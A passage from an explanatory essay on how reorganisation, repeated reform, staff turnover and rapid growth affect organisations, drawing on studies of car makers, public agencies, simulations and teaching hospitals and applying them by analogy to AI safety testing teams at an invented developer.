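before allowing for how wide a range of engines the company made. The multiplier is about 0.7 for a workshop that built one car a year, 1.5 for a company that built 100 and 1.7 for one that built 2,600. It then falls back to about 1 at a million cars. In a workshop there are few routines to break, and Dobrev and colleagues suggest that the giants had the resources to absorb the disruption. The companies in between were complex enough to suffer from a change and not rich enough to sit it out.

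A broad range of products reduced the extra risk. A company that built 2,600 cars a year could cancel it out if its most and least powerful engines differed by at least 67 horsepower. Dobrev and colleagues think this is because broad companies are used to moving people and resources between kinds of work. By that reasoning, a safety team whose members already work on both biology and cybersecurity should find a merger easier than a team of specialists would. This is an analogy, and Dobrev and colleagues did not test it on teams.

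Each earlier shift was also associated with a hazard about 3% lower, but this effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero after a correction for the fact that companies that change aren't a random sample of all companies. It is therefore only weak evidence that organisations learn how to restructure by doing it often. The interaction between change and size remained after the same correction.

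Experience with shifting could also lead companies to shift unnecessarily. A company with 17 earlier shifts was about twice as likely to shift again as one with none, and more than four times as likely in years when the leading companies stayed where they were, so that nothing in the market made a move necessary. Dobrev and colleagues call this a competency trap, in which people repeat what they have learned to do whether or not the situation requires it.

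The car makers also differed from the newspapers in that their hazard did not clearly fall with time since a company's last shift. That is a problem for the idea that change temporarily exposes an organisation to the risks of being new. If the added risk doesn't fade, the harm may come from having moved to the wrong position, and waiting longer between changes won't fix that.

Hannan and colleagues list 13 earlier studies of core changes in organisations such as wineries, hospitals, radio stations and social movements. Most of the researchers took their results as support for the theory. These studies justify expecting some disruption from a change to the core, but they don't provide a number that an AI developer could use in a plan.

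### One reform after another

Public agencies are in some ways a better guide to safety institutes than companies are, because ministers can reorganise an agency repeatedly without it going out of business. Jan Wynen, Koen Verhoest, Bjorn Kleizen and others at the University of Antwerp have studied how these reorganisations affect agency staff.

Wynen, Verhoest and Kleizen (2017), in *More reforms, less innovation?*, examined 45 public organisations in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. They counted a reform whenever an organisation merged, split, gained or lost tasks, changed its legal form or moved to another minister. They graded each reform 1, 2 or 3 for its expected impact and combined them in an index:

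reform history = Σ (strength ÷ years before 2013)²

They then divided the result by the average for all the organisations. A major reform in 2012 adds 9 points, the same reform in 2010 adds 1, and a minor one in 2003 adds 0.01. Nine major reforms in 2010 therefore count the same as one in 2012, so the score reflects recent upheaval as much as repetition. But the researchers got similar results when they simply counted reforms, so a single recent shock probably doesn't explain the pattern.

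To measure culture, Wynen and colleagues asked top managers in 2013 how far innovation, risk-taking, experimentation and creativity characterised their organisation. Organisations that had been through more reform scored lower, and their size, age and type of work did not explain the difference. Because managers may overstate how innovative their organisations are, they also lowered the scores of organisations that claimed an innovative culture but made little use of practices such as customer surveys and quality standards, and the result held.

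An innovative culture is an imperfect proxy for safety performance. The finding is worrying in one respect, because a safety institute needs people who will invent a new test when the old one stops working. But risk-taking also counted as a good thing in the survey, and a reviewer who has become more cautious about approving a dangerous model may be doing the job better.

Badly run organisations may also have attracted more reform. The researchers measured culture only once, so they couldn't check whether it was already weak before the reforms. This concern is weaker for the many reforms that had little to do with how any one organisation was performing. The Flemish government reorganised its whole administration between 2003 and 2006, took over powers from the Belgian state and cut spending after the 2008 financial crisis. But other reforms followed media storms or incidents at a particular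 organisation. A comparison that used only the government-wide reforms would have been more convincing.

The University of Antwerp summarises later studies by the group, which avoid some of these problems by looking at other outcomes. Wynen, Kleizen and Verhoest (2019) followed organisations over time and found that intense sequences of reform went with disproportionately higher rates of absence. This measure doesn't depend on what managers think of their own culture. But a team may have more absences because its members are ill, looking for other jobs or waiting for redundancy, and these causes have different consequences for testing.

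Two findings from 2020 are more directly relevant to safety work. Wynen, Kleizen and colleagues found that repeated reform led public organisations to pay more attention to political signals. This threatens a safety institute's independence if testers begin to guess which findings the minister would rather not read. Some attention to politics is appropriate, though, because the institute is supposed to follow its minister's lawful instructions. The group also linked successive reforms to defensive silence, in which employees withhold information because they fear the consequences of speaking. A tester who withholds a strange result can undo a lot of good testing. Neither study looked at AI, so we can only guess whether testers at a safety institute would react the same way.

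In *Does repeated change paradoxically undermine organizational adaptability?*, Verlinden (2024) studied individual civil servants using data from a Belgian government agency, the Australian Public Service and Flemish municipalities. The more changes people had experienced, the less clear they were about their role, the less autonomy they felt they had and the less they acted on their own initiative. Verlinden concludes that organisations that keep changing to become more adaptable end up less adaptable.

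In her thesis, Verlinden also found that chronic stress distorts people's sense of how often things change at work, which is a reason for caution about that conclusion. If stressed employees remember more changes than there were, and stress also makes them less sure of their role, their survey answers about change and role clarity will be correlated even if the changes did no harm. A researcher could guard against this by taking the number of changes from official records, as Wynen and colleagues did in Flanders. But Verlinden warns managers against relying on such records alone, because people react to the changes they perceive, which may be more or fewer than those on file.

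### Threat rigidity

The Antwerp researchers think threat rigidity explains why people who go through repeated reforms become less flexible, despite having had so much practice. The idea comes from Staw, Sandelands and Dutton's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981). Under threat, people take in less information and use fewer channels to get it, and control moves to fewer people higher in the hierarchy. Both changes push an organisation towards whatever response it knows best.

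The idea helps explain why a reform can have the opposite effect from the one its sponsors wanted. Wynen and colleagues describe senior managers who, after each reform, have to win the trust of a new minister and meet a new set of targets. These managers have good reason to avoid mistakes, so they tighten procedures and make more decisions themselves. Their staff don't know who will keep which job, and a bad appraisal during a reshuffle can harm their prospects. It is safest for them to do what they have always done and not stand out.

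For example, a tester on a safety team might notice that a model behaves oddly in long conversations, which none of the standard tests cover. Before the reorganisation, she would have spent two days looking into it. Now her new manager wants the standard results by Thursday, so she sends only those. The manager, who wants no surprises in his first month, passes a one-line summary to a single executive. The people who could have recognised the problem don't hear about it, even though everyone has followed the procedure.

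Staw and colleagues acknowledged that rigidity can also be useful. When the danger is familiar, a well-practised routine under central command may be the quickest response. For example, a developer whose model weights are being stolen probably wants a few people to take charge and follow the plan. Rigidity is harmful when the danger is new, as dangers from AI often are.

The evidence that reorganisation causes threat rigidity is largely indirect. Staw and colleagues based their case on existing research, much of it on stress in individuals and small groups. In a later study cited by Wynen and colleagues, Dutton found that top managers in a crisis increased monitoring and left lower levels out of decisions. Wynen and colleagues did not measure centralisation in Flanders, but they offer threat rigidity as the most likely explanation for what they found there. Verlinden's evidence is more direct,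 since a loss of autonomy and initiative is roughly what the theory predicts, but exhaustion could produce much the same answers. *Old Habits Die Hard*, a review of research on threat rigidity by DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), found that the field still has to clarify what kinds of threat make people rigid and under what conditions.

That gap matters here because a restructuring does not threaten everyone. Amabile and Conti (1999) applied the theory to a company that was cutting jobs, where employees almost certainly saw a threat to their interests. A safety team that gains staff, money and the right to delay a launch has also been restructured, but its members may be delighted. If threat rigidity is the right explanation, the harm should be concentrated where people expect to lose something, and it should shrink once the threat has passed and they expect no other. This would explain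 why repeated reforms do more damage than an isolated one, since people who expect another reorganisation never feel safe.

### Whether leaders can soften the harm

There isn't much evidence on whether good leadership makes a large difference, although one might expect it to, since so much depends on what people fear. In the Silicon Valley study, share price growth unexpectedly slowed slightly less when an outside chief executive arrived along with the new employment model, by about 3% a month instead of 5%. Hannan and colleagues suggest that employees feel more betrayed when the leaders who made them a promise are the ones who break it. However, the gap between the two figures is small for a sample of 42 companies, and the hazard of failure was almost identical in the two cases.

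The Antwerp group began a project in 2021 on whether leaders' behaviour can reduce the harm of repeated reform. The researchers planned to measure stress from the cortisol in employees' hair, so that they wouldn't have to rely on employees' own reports. The group has also studied whether satisfaction with how managers handled change helps explain bullying and harassment after workplace changes in the Australian civil service.

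Research on emergencies suggests ways to reduce rigid responses. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) points to two sets of practices. One comes from high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous operations such as aircraft carriers with few accidents. The other is crew resource management, which trains aircraft crews to share information and junior members to challenge the captain. Both counter the tendencies that Staw and colleagues described by keeping information moving and letting junior people interrupt those above them. These habits may be harder to keep up during a reorganisation, which can last a year, than in an emergency, which lasts hours or days, but they take little effort to try. During its move, Larch could hold a short weekly meeting at which the most junior tester speaks first, about anything that looked wrong and that no standard test would have caught.

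## Why reorganisation can renew an organisation

A safety team that is left alone avoids this disruption, but its work can still get worse if it doesn't adapt as AI models change. This risk is the main argument for restructuring. The evidence for the argument comes from mathematical models, computer simulations and a few studies of companies. None of this evidence comes from AI developers or safety institutes, so applying it to safety work is again extrapolation.

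### Obsolescence

Organisational obsolescence is the decline of an ageing organisation that can't keep up with changes around it. Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos, in *Organizational Obsolescence, Drifting Tastes, and Age-Dependence in Organizational Life Chances*, treat what a company offers and what its customers want as positions in a space of features, such as the colour and taste of a beer. Customers' tastes drift, and a company follows them more slowly as it ages. In their model,

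appeal of the offer = fit with customers' tastes × *g*

where *g* is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the company gets better at serving its customers. Experience can't make up for a poor fit, since at best it brings *g* up to 1. A company can become obsolete in this way even if its competitors never improve.

For a safety team, the equivalent is how well its tests fit the dangers of current models. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new team's tests fit perfectly (1.0) but its inexperienced testers get only 60% of the value out of them. Multiplying the two gives a score of 0.60. A year later the fit has slipped to 0.9 but the testers get 80%, so the score rises to 0.72. By year four the testers get 97%, but the fit has fallen to 0.6, so the score is 0.58, slightly lower than when the team started.

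Le Mens and colleagues fitted their model to data on American microbreweries and brewpubs, and found obsolescence among the brewpubs. A brewpub with outdated beers loses customers and eventually closes. An obsolete safety team may continue for years because customers can't see safety testing.

In principle the team could avoid this by updating its work a little at a time, but *Age-Related Structural Inertia* (2014) offers a reason why that gets harder. It assumes that people resist changing a feature of their organisation more strongly the longer they have worked with it. Resistance therefore starts low in a new organisation and rises as staff and procedures grow older together. Fewer procedures then change, so the remaining ones grow older still. In the model, steady staff turnover doesn't stop this. In a reanalysis of patents from biotechnology firms, older firms moved into new areas of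 research more slowly, which fits the prediction.

If that is right, someone with authority may have to force a change that staff would never make by themselves. But most AI safety teams are only a few years old, so by the same reasoning they should still find gradual change fairly easy.

### How a group learns from its newcomers

A team can also stop improving because its members have come to agree. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) simulates how this happens. It distinguishes exploration, such as experimenting with new methods, from exploitation, which means refining and using the methods an organisation already has. Exploitation brings benefits sooner and more reliably, so organisations that learn from experience tend to favour it increasingly, which can ruin them in the long run.

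March's simulated world consists of 30 yes-or-no facts. Each of 50 people starts with a random answer (yes, no or no opinion) for each fact. The organisation also has a code, a shared set of accepted answers that starts blank. For a safety team, the code would be something like its testing handbook.

In each period, a person who disagrees with an answer in the code adopts the code's answer with probability *p*₁. The code also changes to match the people who are right about more facts than it is. If the members of this group who disagree with the code on a question outnumber those who agree by *k*, the code keeps its old answer with probability (1 − *p*₂)^*k*, where *p*₂ is the speed at which it changes. Nobody checks the facts directly, so everyone can also pick up errors.

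For example, Larch, the invented developer, has three testers and a handbook that answers four questions. The last answer, that Larch's models cannot hide an ability during a test, is false.

| Question | Handbook | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right |
| 2 | wrong | right | right | right |
| 3 | right | right | right | right |
| 4 | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

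The handbook has two right answers and all three testers have more, so all three can influence it. On question 2 they all disagree with the handbook, so *k* is 3. With *p*₂ set at 0.5, the chance that the handbook still has the error after a month is only one in eight. On question 4 Ben and Chloe outvote Ana, so the handbook's answer stays the same.

Suppose the handbook's answer to question 2 is now right. Ben and Chloe then have no more right answers than the handbook, so only Ana's answers can improve it. Each month, if she still believes her answer to question 4, there is a 50% chance that it goes into the handbook. But she is also under pressure to conform. If the testers conform at the start of each month and the handbook changes afterwards, the chance that the right answer ever gets in is (1 − *p*₁)/(1 + *p*₁). That is 82% if Ana conforms slowly (*p*₁ = 0.1) and 5% if she conforms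 quickly (*p*₁ = 0.9). Once she adopts the handbook's answer, all three testers agree with the handbook and the mistake is permanent.

March's full simulation, which he ran 80 times for each setting, gave the same result on a larger scale. Organisations ended up knowing most when the code changed quickly and people conformed to it slowly. A mixture of fast and slow conformers also did better than a group who all conformed at the mixture's average speed. The fast conformers gained from having slow colleagues, who got nothing in return, so few people would have a reason to choose to conform slowly.

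### Why some turnover helps and too much does not

Newcomers can do what Ana failed to do, and they matter more when the world changes. Suppose Ana has given in, so the handbook and the testers are all right on questions 1 to 3 and wrong on question 4. A recruit with random opinions has a one-in-three chance of being right on each question. To influence the handbook, she must beat its score of three by getting all four right, which only one recruit in 81 would do.

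Then Larch trains a new kind of model, and the correct answers to questions 1 and 2 reverse, so the handbook is now right only on question 3. The testers share its mistakes, so none of them can correct it. A recruit now needs only two right answers to do better than the handbook, and 33 in 81 would have them. Some of these recruits will be wrong about question 3 and may spread that error too, but on balance they improve the handbook.

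When March gave each fact a 2% chance of reversing each period, the accuracy of the code in an organisation without turnover first rose and then fell until it was no better than chance. With 10% of the staff replaced each period, the code stayed moderately accurate throughout. The recruits knew less, on average, than the people they replaced, but they helped because they knew different things.

If turnover is too high, nobody stays long enough to learn what the organisation already knows. If 10% of people leave each month, the average stay is ten months, and if half leave, it is two. When the facts were stable, more turnover made the code less accurate if people learned from it slowly, but a moderate amount made it more accurate if they learned fast. In both cases, turnover reduced how much the average individual knew.

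That last result is a serious problem for safety teams, because much of safety testing is interpreting test results, and the people who do this may know less even as the handbook improves. Turnover therefore helps only to the extent that testers rely on the shared methods.

The model also depends on the code changing to match the beliefs of the people who know most. A company can often identify its best salespeople from their sales, but a developer may have no such record for its testers, because the accidents that would prove one of them right are rare. It may therefore adopt a confident person's mistakes. March also drew his recruits at random, and he warned that hiring people who already think like the organisation would waste much of the benefit. A developer that hires all its testers from two or three similar laboratories could gain few new ideas even with high turnover.

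March modelled staff turnover, not restructuring. Moving a biology tester into the cybersecurity team might plausibly have a similar effect, because she would be a newcomer whose views differ from the team's, and the organisation would keep her knowledge. But his simulation has only one group, so it can't show whether such moves work.

### Switching between two structures

Some organisations centralise, decentralise a few years later and then centralise again. Nickerson and Zenger (2002) argue in *Being Efficiently Fickle* that this switching can be efficient even when nothing outside the organisation has changed. Their argument applies when managers can choose only between distinct structures but want something in between.

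Reorganisation can renew an organisation because habits change more slowly than organisation charts. After testers move from a separate safety team into research groups, they keep consulting their old colleagues for a while, so the organisation temporarily has some of the benefits of both structures. The benefits of the old structure fade as people adjust, and managers can restore them by switching back. Structural inertia, which makes change risky in Hannan and Freeman's theory, helps here by preserving part of what the previous structure did well.

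Suppose Larch wants its testers to be independent of the researchers but close enough to them to know what a new model can do. If the testers work in a separate team, they score 100 for independence and 40 for closeness once their habits have fully settled. If they work in the research groups, the scores are reversed. Testers need closeness to find a problem and independence to report it, and a finding helps only if they can do both, so let safety performance be the lower of the two scores. Performance then ends at 40 under either structure if Larch never changes it. If habits were halfway between the two, both scores would be 70, and so would performance.

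Suppose habits move half the remaining distance towards the current structure each year. If Larch switches every *T* years, its habits will eventually swing back and forth, getting at most 1/(1 + 2^−*T*) of the way to either extreme. If it switches every year, that maximum is two-thirds, and performance stays between 60 and 70. The last column of the table subtracts 80 point-months for each switch, which is the transition loss from the earlier break-even example.

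| Time between switches | Average performance if switching is free | Average if each switch costs 80 point-months |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 40 | 40 |
| 4 years | 54 | 52 |
| 2 years | 60 | 57 |
| 1 year | 65 | 58 |
| 3 months | 69 | 42 |

If switching caused no losses, Larch should do it constantly. With the losses included, the best interval is about 15 months, and switching every three months is hardly better than never switching. Yearly switching stops being worthwhile once the loss from each switch reaches about 300 point-months. Losses could rise to that level, since the Antwerp research on repeated reform suggests that people who expect another reorganisation become more guarded, which would make each switch more damaging than the one before.

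A more basic objection is that Larch may not have to choose between closeness and independence. If it puts testers in research groups and gives each of them the right to hold a release, it may get both. The case for switching holds only if no stable combination of this kind works. Such a combination might not last, for example because testers who eat lunch with the researchers every day become reluctant to use their right. But managers should try it before they commit to a cycle of reorganisations.

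Companies have faced the same choice. Boumgarden, Nickerson and Zenger (2012), in *Sailing into the Wind*, compared switching between goals with ambidexterity, which means pursuing both at once. Their case studies suggest that switching may give better results in the long run, and that ambidexterity adds a little when companies use it within longer periods devoted mainly to one goal. *Renewal through reorganization* (2009) describes a related idea, "compensatory fit", in which informal working relations provide something valuable that the new formal structure neglects, so a manager who wants that benefit has to leave the old relations alone. Vermeulen, Puranam and Gulati (2010), in *Change for Change's Sake*, instead discuss restructuring as a way to disrupt informal networks and improve communication, and give Cisco Systems as one successful example. Both views can be right, depending on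 whether old friendships in a safety team help warnings pass between departments or keep outsiders from being heard.

### Searching separately, then rejoining

Restructuring can also help an organisation that has run out of small improvements. Suppose Larch's biology and cybersecurity testers share a pool of computers, and each group can use either an old or a new method. The scores below are invented.

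| Methods in use | Biology testing | Cybersecurity testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both old | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| New biology, old cybersecurity | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Old biology, new cybersecurity | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Both new | 8 | 6 | 14 |

A single manager who changes one method at a time, and accepts only changes that raise the total, will never leave the first row. If the two groups decide separately, the biologists adopt their new method because it raises their own score from 5 to 7. The new method also takes up most of the computers, so the cybersecurity testing score falls from 5 to 1. The cybersecurity testers then have a strong reason to change their method too, and when they do, the total rises to 14.

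*Temporarily Divide to Conquer* (2003), a simulation study by Nicolaj Siggelkow and Daniel Levinthal, found that firms whose activities affect one another extensively did best in the long run when they were divided for a time and then reunited. The division reduced performance in the short run, and its best length tended to grow as the activities became more closely connected.

*Organizing to Strategize in the Face of Interactions* (Rivkin and Siggelkow, 2006) describes a version of the simulation. Each firm makes eight yes-or-no decisions, which gives 256 possible combinations. The value of each decision depends on the other seven, and a computer draws these values at random. One firm makes all its decisions together. Another splits them between two departments, each of which considers only its own results. A third is split this way for the first 50 periods and then unites. Rivkin and Siggelkow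 ran the firms for 200 periods and averaged the results over 1,000 sets of values.

The united firm did better than the divided one at first, because it rejected every change that would hurt the whole. It then got stuck on mediocre combinations, and the divided firm eventually overtook it. But the divided firm's departments could go on undoing each other's work indefinitely, and they passed up changes that would have helped the firm as a whole. The firm that split and reunited did best, because its departments had found a promising combination that a single management could then improve. The change didn't have to come after exactly 50 periods.

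A successful reorganisation doesn't prove that the old structure was a mistake. In this simulation, the united structure was the worst of the three in the long run for firms that kept it from the start, but the best firm finished with it.

Rivkin and Siggelkow also found two situations in which a temporary division brings no benefit. If the decisions don't affect one another, every firm reaches the best combination anyway. And if a firm starts close to the best combination, separate searching can lead it away, so it does better to stay united. They illustrate the importance of the starting point with two American financial companies that moved onto the internet. Charles Schwab set up a separate online broker in 1995 and let it design its own prices and software. Customers disliked having two sets of prices under one brand, and Schwab reunited the businesses in 1998, keeping the flat commissions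 that the online unit had introduced. The fund company Vanguard never created a separate unit. It already sold directly to customers and sent them information by mail, so the internet required much less change. These cases don't test the idea, since two companies can differ in many ways besides their starting points.

A safety team can add a newly discovered pathogen to an existing set of questions without splitting up. Moving from tests of what a chatbot writes to tests of what an AI agent does over several days is a larger change, because it affects which computers testers need, which experts they hire and how long a release has to wait, and those decisions affect one another. For a change like that, separate groups might reasonably spend a few months on different approaches before a single manager combines them.

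Someone does have to combine them. In another of Rivkin and Siggelkow's simulations, the eight decisions fell into two unrelated sets. Firms did best when each department handled part of both sets and a chief executive could reject harmful combinations, because a change in one department kept forcing the other to look for something better. Firms with the same overlap but no chief executive did worst.

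### Evidence from companies

There is less field evidence for these models than the simulations might suggest. *Seeds of change* (Raveendran, 2020) is the largest direct test of whether companies move back and forth between structures. It covers 102 reorganisations at 34 mobile phone manufacturers between 1983 and 2008. Raveendran classified each business unit by whether it grouped people with the same expertise, such as a global research laboratory, or people with different expertise who worked on one product or market.

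Companies tended to reorganise away from their existing structure, with those that had more single-expertise units moving towards mixed ones, and vice versa. They also left single-expertise structures sooner than mixed ones. Based on the published coefficient, a company with three-quarters of its units of the single-expertise type would reorganise again in less than half the time taken by a company with one-quarter. Raveendran's explanation is that engineers learn to work with other engineers faster than with salespeople, so the company reaches its goal, and the limits of the structure, earlier.

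The direction of the changes could be a statistical accident, since a company with an unusual structure will probably have a more ordinary one after its next reorganisation, whatever its reasons for reorganising. Raveendran accepts that her sample is too small to rule this out, though such an accident wouldn't explain the difference in timing. The larger limitation for safety work is that she measured which structures companies chose and when, but not whether they performed better afterwards. She cites earlier work, including Karim's studies, on companies that reorganise repeatedly to innovate or become more efficient, but a company can want to innovate without succeeding. Among studies of core changes more generally, some found higher failure rates, others found little effect and a few found better performance.

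If Raveendran is right about why the timing differs, a merger of safety testers with researchers should take longer to settle than a move that groups testers with other testers. Three months could easily be too early to judge the merger.

Managers may also misjudge whether their way of organising work is effective. Levinthal and Schliesmann (2025) note in *Cautious Exploitation* that even a very effective one will sometimes produce a disappointing result. In their model, organisations adapted well in a wide variety of settings when they revised their beliefs slowly and mostly kept using what seemed to work. This is a reason not to restructure after every bad quarter. But waiting is also risky for safety teams, because a missed danger may be bad luck or the first sign that their tests are obsolete, and an accident could happen before they have enough evidence to tell which.

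### Averages and disasters

The simulations score an organisation on how much it knows or how well it performs on average, and none of them includes an event that can't be undone. In the Larch example, dividing the testers eventually raises the total score from 10 to 14, but cybersecurity testing first drops from 5 to 1, and a model released in the meantime could give criminals a working attack tool.

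March recognised that variable results help organisations trying to come first and hurt those trying not to come last. Safety work is mostly about not coming last. Suppose the quality of an old team's tests averages 100 with a standard deviation of 5, and a dangerous model gets through whenever quality falls below 85. The old team's tests fall below 85 about 0.13% of the time. If a new team averages 103 with a standard deviation of 10, its tests are better on average but fall below 85 about 3.6% of the time, 27 times as often.

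The best reply is that an unchanged safety function can also miss a disaster, and becomes more likely to as models improve. The earlier risk calculation, in which restructuring took until about month 28 to become worthwhile, assumed that the old arrangement would not get worse. Suppose instead that its performance falls by one point a month, while the new arrangement keeps up with the technology after the same initial drop to 80. As before, the risk of a grave accident is 1% a month at a performance of 100, and doubles with every ten points lost.

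Restructuring is more dangerous for the first six months, with a 14% chance of at least one grave accident, compared with 7% if the organisation is left unchanged. The cumulative risks become equal by about month 13, and after two years they are 23% with restructuring and 46% without it. Even if the new arrangement ages as fast as the old one, they become equal by about month 18.

The figures are invented, but they show that the two sides disagree about whether the old tests still work. Someone who thinks they do should object to restructuring because of the first six months, while someone who thinks they are already failing should be more afraid of the second year. Both can accept the same theory of organisations, and they could settle part of the argument by hiding known faults in a current model and counting how many the present team finds.

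If the team finds most of them, the case for renewal is weak. If it misses many, managers still need to know why, because a team that lacks computers or testing time needs more of them rather than a new structure. Restructuring makes most sense when the dangers have changed a great deal, the necessary changes depend on one another, and the present structure hinders them. Managers also have to keep the new structure long enough for its benefits to outweigh what was lost in the transition.

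Larch can reduce the early danger by keeping the old tests running while a separate group develops new ones. If that limited the initial drop to 90 instead of 80, the chance of a grave accident in the first six months would fall from 14% to about 8%, close to the 7% risk if Larch changed nothing. Larch would have to pay for two sets of tests during the move and hold back a release if either set revealed a serious problem.

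## Rapid growth and the loss of experienced people

An organisation needs people who know its old tests if it is to keep running them while it builds new ones. An organisation that is growing fast or losing staff may have few such people left, even if its organisation chart hasn't changed.

### The arithmetic of newcomers

Suppose Larch, the invented developer, starts the year with 100 safety staff and ends it with 200, and 20 of the original staff leave along the way. Eighty of the originals remain, so the other 120 people, or 60% of the team, are newcomers. More generally, if a team grows to *g* times its size and loses a share *l* of its original members, the newcomers' share is

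1 − (1 − *l*)/*g*

Growth accounts for most of the newcomers. If nobody had left, half the team would still be new, whereas a team that stayed at 100 and replaced its 20 leavers would have only 20% newcomers. If Larch keeps doubling and losing a fifth of its people each year, newcomers will make up 60% of the team every year, and after three years only 51 of its 800 staff will remember how the team worked at the start.

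The effect on reviews is proportionally larger than the rise in the share of new staff. Suppose three people, picked at random, check each test report. The chance that all three have been there less than a year is 0.7% in the team that stayed at 100 and 21% in the team that doubled.

Rapid growth also leaves fewer experienced people to supervise each newcomer. The stable team has four experienced people for each newcomer, while the doubled team has two for every three. If a newcomer needs four hours a week of an experienced colleague's time, each experienced person spends one hour a week on training in the stable team and six in the doubled one.

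The economist Edith Penrose based a theory of company growth on this kind of constraint. In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), she argued that a company can hire managers quickly, but they can only gain experience of working together in that company by doing so. The existing managers have to plan the expansion and bring the newcomers into it, so their time limits how fast the company can grow without losing efficiency. Her reasoning about managers plausibly applies to testers too.

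If each of Larch's experienced testers can spare the four hours a week it takes to train one newcomer, the 80 who stayed can support a team of 160. If 40 had left instead of 20, the remaining 60 could support only 120. Each departure lowers the maximum team size by two, because Larch loses both the leaver and the newcomer they would have trained.

Larch may still decide to exceed the limit, since more people get more done. If a newcomer does half as much as an experienced tester in the first year, the team of 200 does about 45% more work than the stable team of 100, even after subtracting the hours spent on training. Exceeding the limit is worthwhile for clearing a backlog of routine tests, but less so for deciding whether a strange result is dangerous, because that may depend on whether anyone involved has seen something like it before.

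### Knowledge that leaves with people

Some of what experienced people know isn't in any handbook. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote about this tacit knowledge, which people use but can't fully put into words. For example, a tester at Larch may have learned that when a model gives a very short answer to a chemistry question, the testing software has usually cut it off. She reruns the question without thinking about it. After she leaves, a newcomer follows the written instructions and records a low score, which makes the model look safer than it is.

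How much a team loses when people leave depends partly on the work. In *Cohort Turnover and Productivity*, Huckman and Barro (2005) discuss two studies by Linda Argote and colleagues. One suggests that turnover does little harm where work is standardised, because newcomers can learn it from written procedures. The other, an experiment, found that turnover hurt groups less on complex tasks that called for innovation than on simple ones. Huckman and Barro conclude that work needing moderate innovation may suffer most from turnover. Much safety testing seems to fit this description, since testers run a standard set of questions and then have to interpret answers that the question writers did not foresee.

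Newcomers are also badly placed to challenge a decision. They don't know whether three days of testing is normal or unacceptable, or how the executive who chairs the release meeting reacts to objections. An experienced tester can point out that the company missed a problem the last time it skipped a test. On the other hand, newcomers have no past decisions to defend, which may make it easier for them to object. Research on turnover mostly measures departures, output and errors rather than objections, so it doesn't show which effect is stronger.

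### Turnover and performance across many organisations

Three groups of researchers published meta-analyses of turnover in 2013, each combining the results of many earlier studies. Hancock, Allen and colleagues used 48 samples in *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance* and found an average correlation of −0.03 between turnover and performance, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. The correlation between turnover and quality and safety, measured in ordinary workplaces rather than in AI, was −0.12. If the scores follow bell curves, an organisation with below-average turnover has about a 54% chance of above-average quality and safety, compared with about 46% for one with above-average turnover.

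According to The Psychologist, Park and Shaw concluded more categorically that "lower turnover is always better", although they found no relationship between dismissals and performance. One possible explanation is that the cost of replacing people who don't fit cancels out the gain from losing them.

The third group, Heavey, Holwerda and Hausknecht, also studied the causes of turnover. Because the three meta-analyses had only 29 studies in common, Hancock, Allen and Soelberg (2016) merged them in *Collective turnover* and added newer studies, for a total of 159. The overall correlation between turnover and performance was again slight, at −0.04, but it was stronger for efficiency (−0.11) and innovation (−0.23).

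These correlations don't show that departures cause the poor performance, since people may leave because their organisation is already doing badly. Hancock and colleagues found no clear link between past performance and later turnover, which counts against that explanation. But they also found more turnover where teamwork, commitment and leadership were weak, and any of those weaknesses could damage performance even if nobody left.

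Some theorists expect performance to peak at a moderate rate of turnover. The 2016 analysis found a curved relationship between turnover and performance and suggested that it might have such a peak. However, the term that measures the curve averaged only +0.004, and a positive value would ordinarily mean that the harm levels off as turnover rises, not that performance peaks. A manager can't derive a healthy turnover rate from this result.

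Turnover can have a small average effect on performance even when individual departures have large effects in opposite directions. *Do Good or Poor Performers Leave*, a 1987 meta-analysis of 24 studies and 7,717 people, found a correlation of −0.28 between performance and leaving, according to its published summary. Leavers therefore tended to be weaker performers, and losing them would do less harm than the turnover rate implied. This may be less true of AI safety staff, since the best of them can easily find other work. Hausknecht and Holwerda (2013), in *When Does Employee Turnover Matter?*, note that research has not consistently linked overall turnover rates to performance. This would be expected if the effect depends on who leaves, when they leave, and who remains.

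### The yearly changeover in hospitals

Teaching hospitals give a clearer view of what happens when many people change jobs at once. Every July, the most senior trainee doctors in American hospitals move on, new graduates arrive and everyone in between moves up a level. On the first day, a new doctor may have the duties that someone with a year's experience had in June. Huckman and Barro call this cohort turnover, in which many experienced people leave together and a similar number of new people replace them. The turnover happens at a set time each year, so it can't be the result of bad management.

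Huckman and Barro used records from about 700 hospitals a year between 1993 and 2001 to measure how results in teaching hospitals changed between April–May and July–August. They subtracted the change over the same months in hospitals without trainees to remove seasonal effects common to both. In hospitals with many trainees, patients stayed 1.9% longer after the changeover. The death rate, normally 2.82%, rose by 0.12 percentage points, or about 12 more deaths for every 10,000 patients. Both effects faded over the following six months. They found no sign that healthier patients were avoiding these hospitals in July, which could have produced the same figures. *New Hospital Residents and Increased Mortality* (2005), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, puts the national total at roughly 1,500 to 2,750 deaths a year that came earlier than they otherwise would have.

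Later reviews disagree about whether the rise in deaths is real. In *July Effect* (2011), Young, Ranji and colleagues reviewed 39 studies, 27 of which reported on deaths. Only six of the 27 found an increase, but five of those six were among the 11 better-designed studies. Young and colleagues concluded that deaths do rise, but by an uncertain amount.

Zogg, Metcalfe and colleagues reviewed 113 studies in *Reassessing the July Effect* and came to the opposite conclusion. Of those studies, 92 found no effect. In the pooled results, patients' odds of dying were 1.01 times as high early in the training year as later (95% range 0.98 to 1.05). Leaving out the weaker studies barely changed the estimate.

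The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Huckman and Barro's result amounts to an odds ratio of about 1.04, which is within that range and also within the range of 0.96 to 1.11 from the pooled studies that, like theirs, compared the start of the training year with the end. Many single studies were too small to detect an effect of this size. Young and colleagues calculate that a study needs 48,000 patients to detect a 10% difference in deaths, so detecting a 4% difference would take roughly 300,000. *A nationwide retrospective study of the July effect*, on bleeding in the upper gut, found no significant difference, but its results were compatible with anything from 14% lower odds of death to 40% higher. Taken together, the research rules out a large rise in deaths every July, but not a small one.

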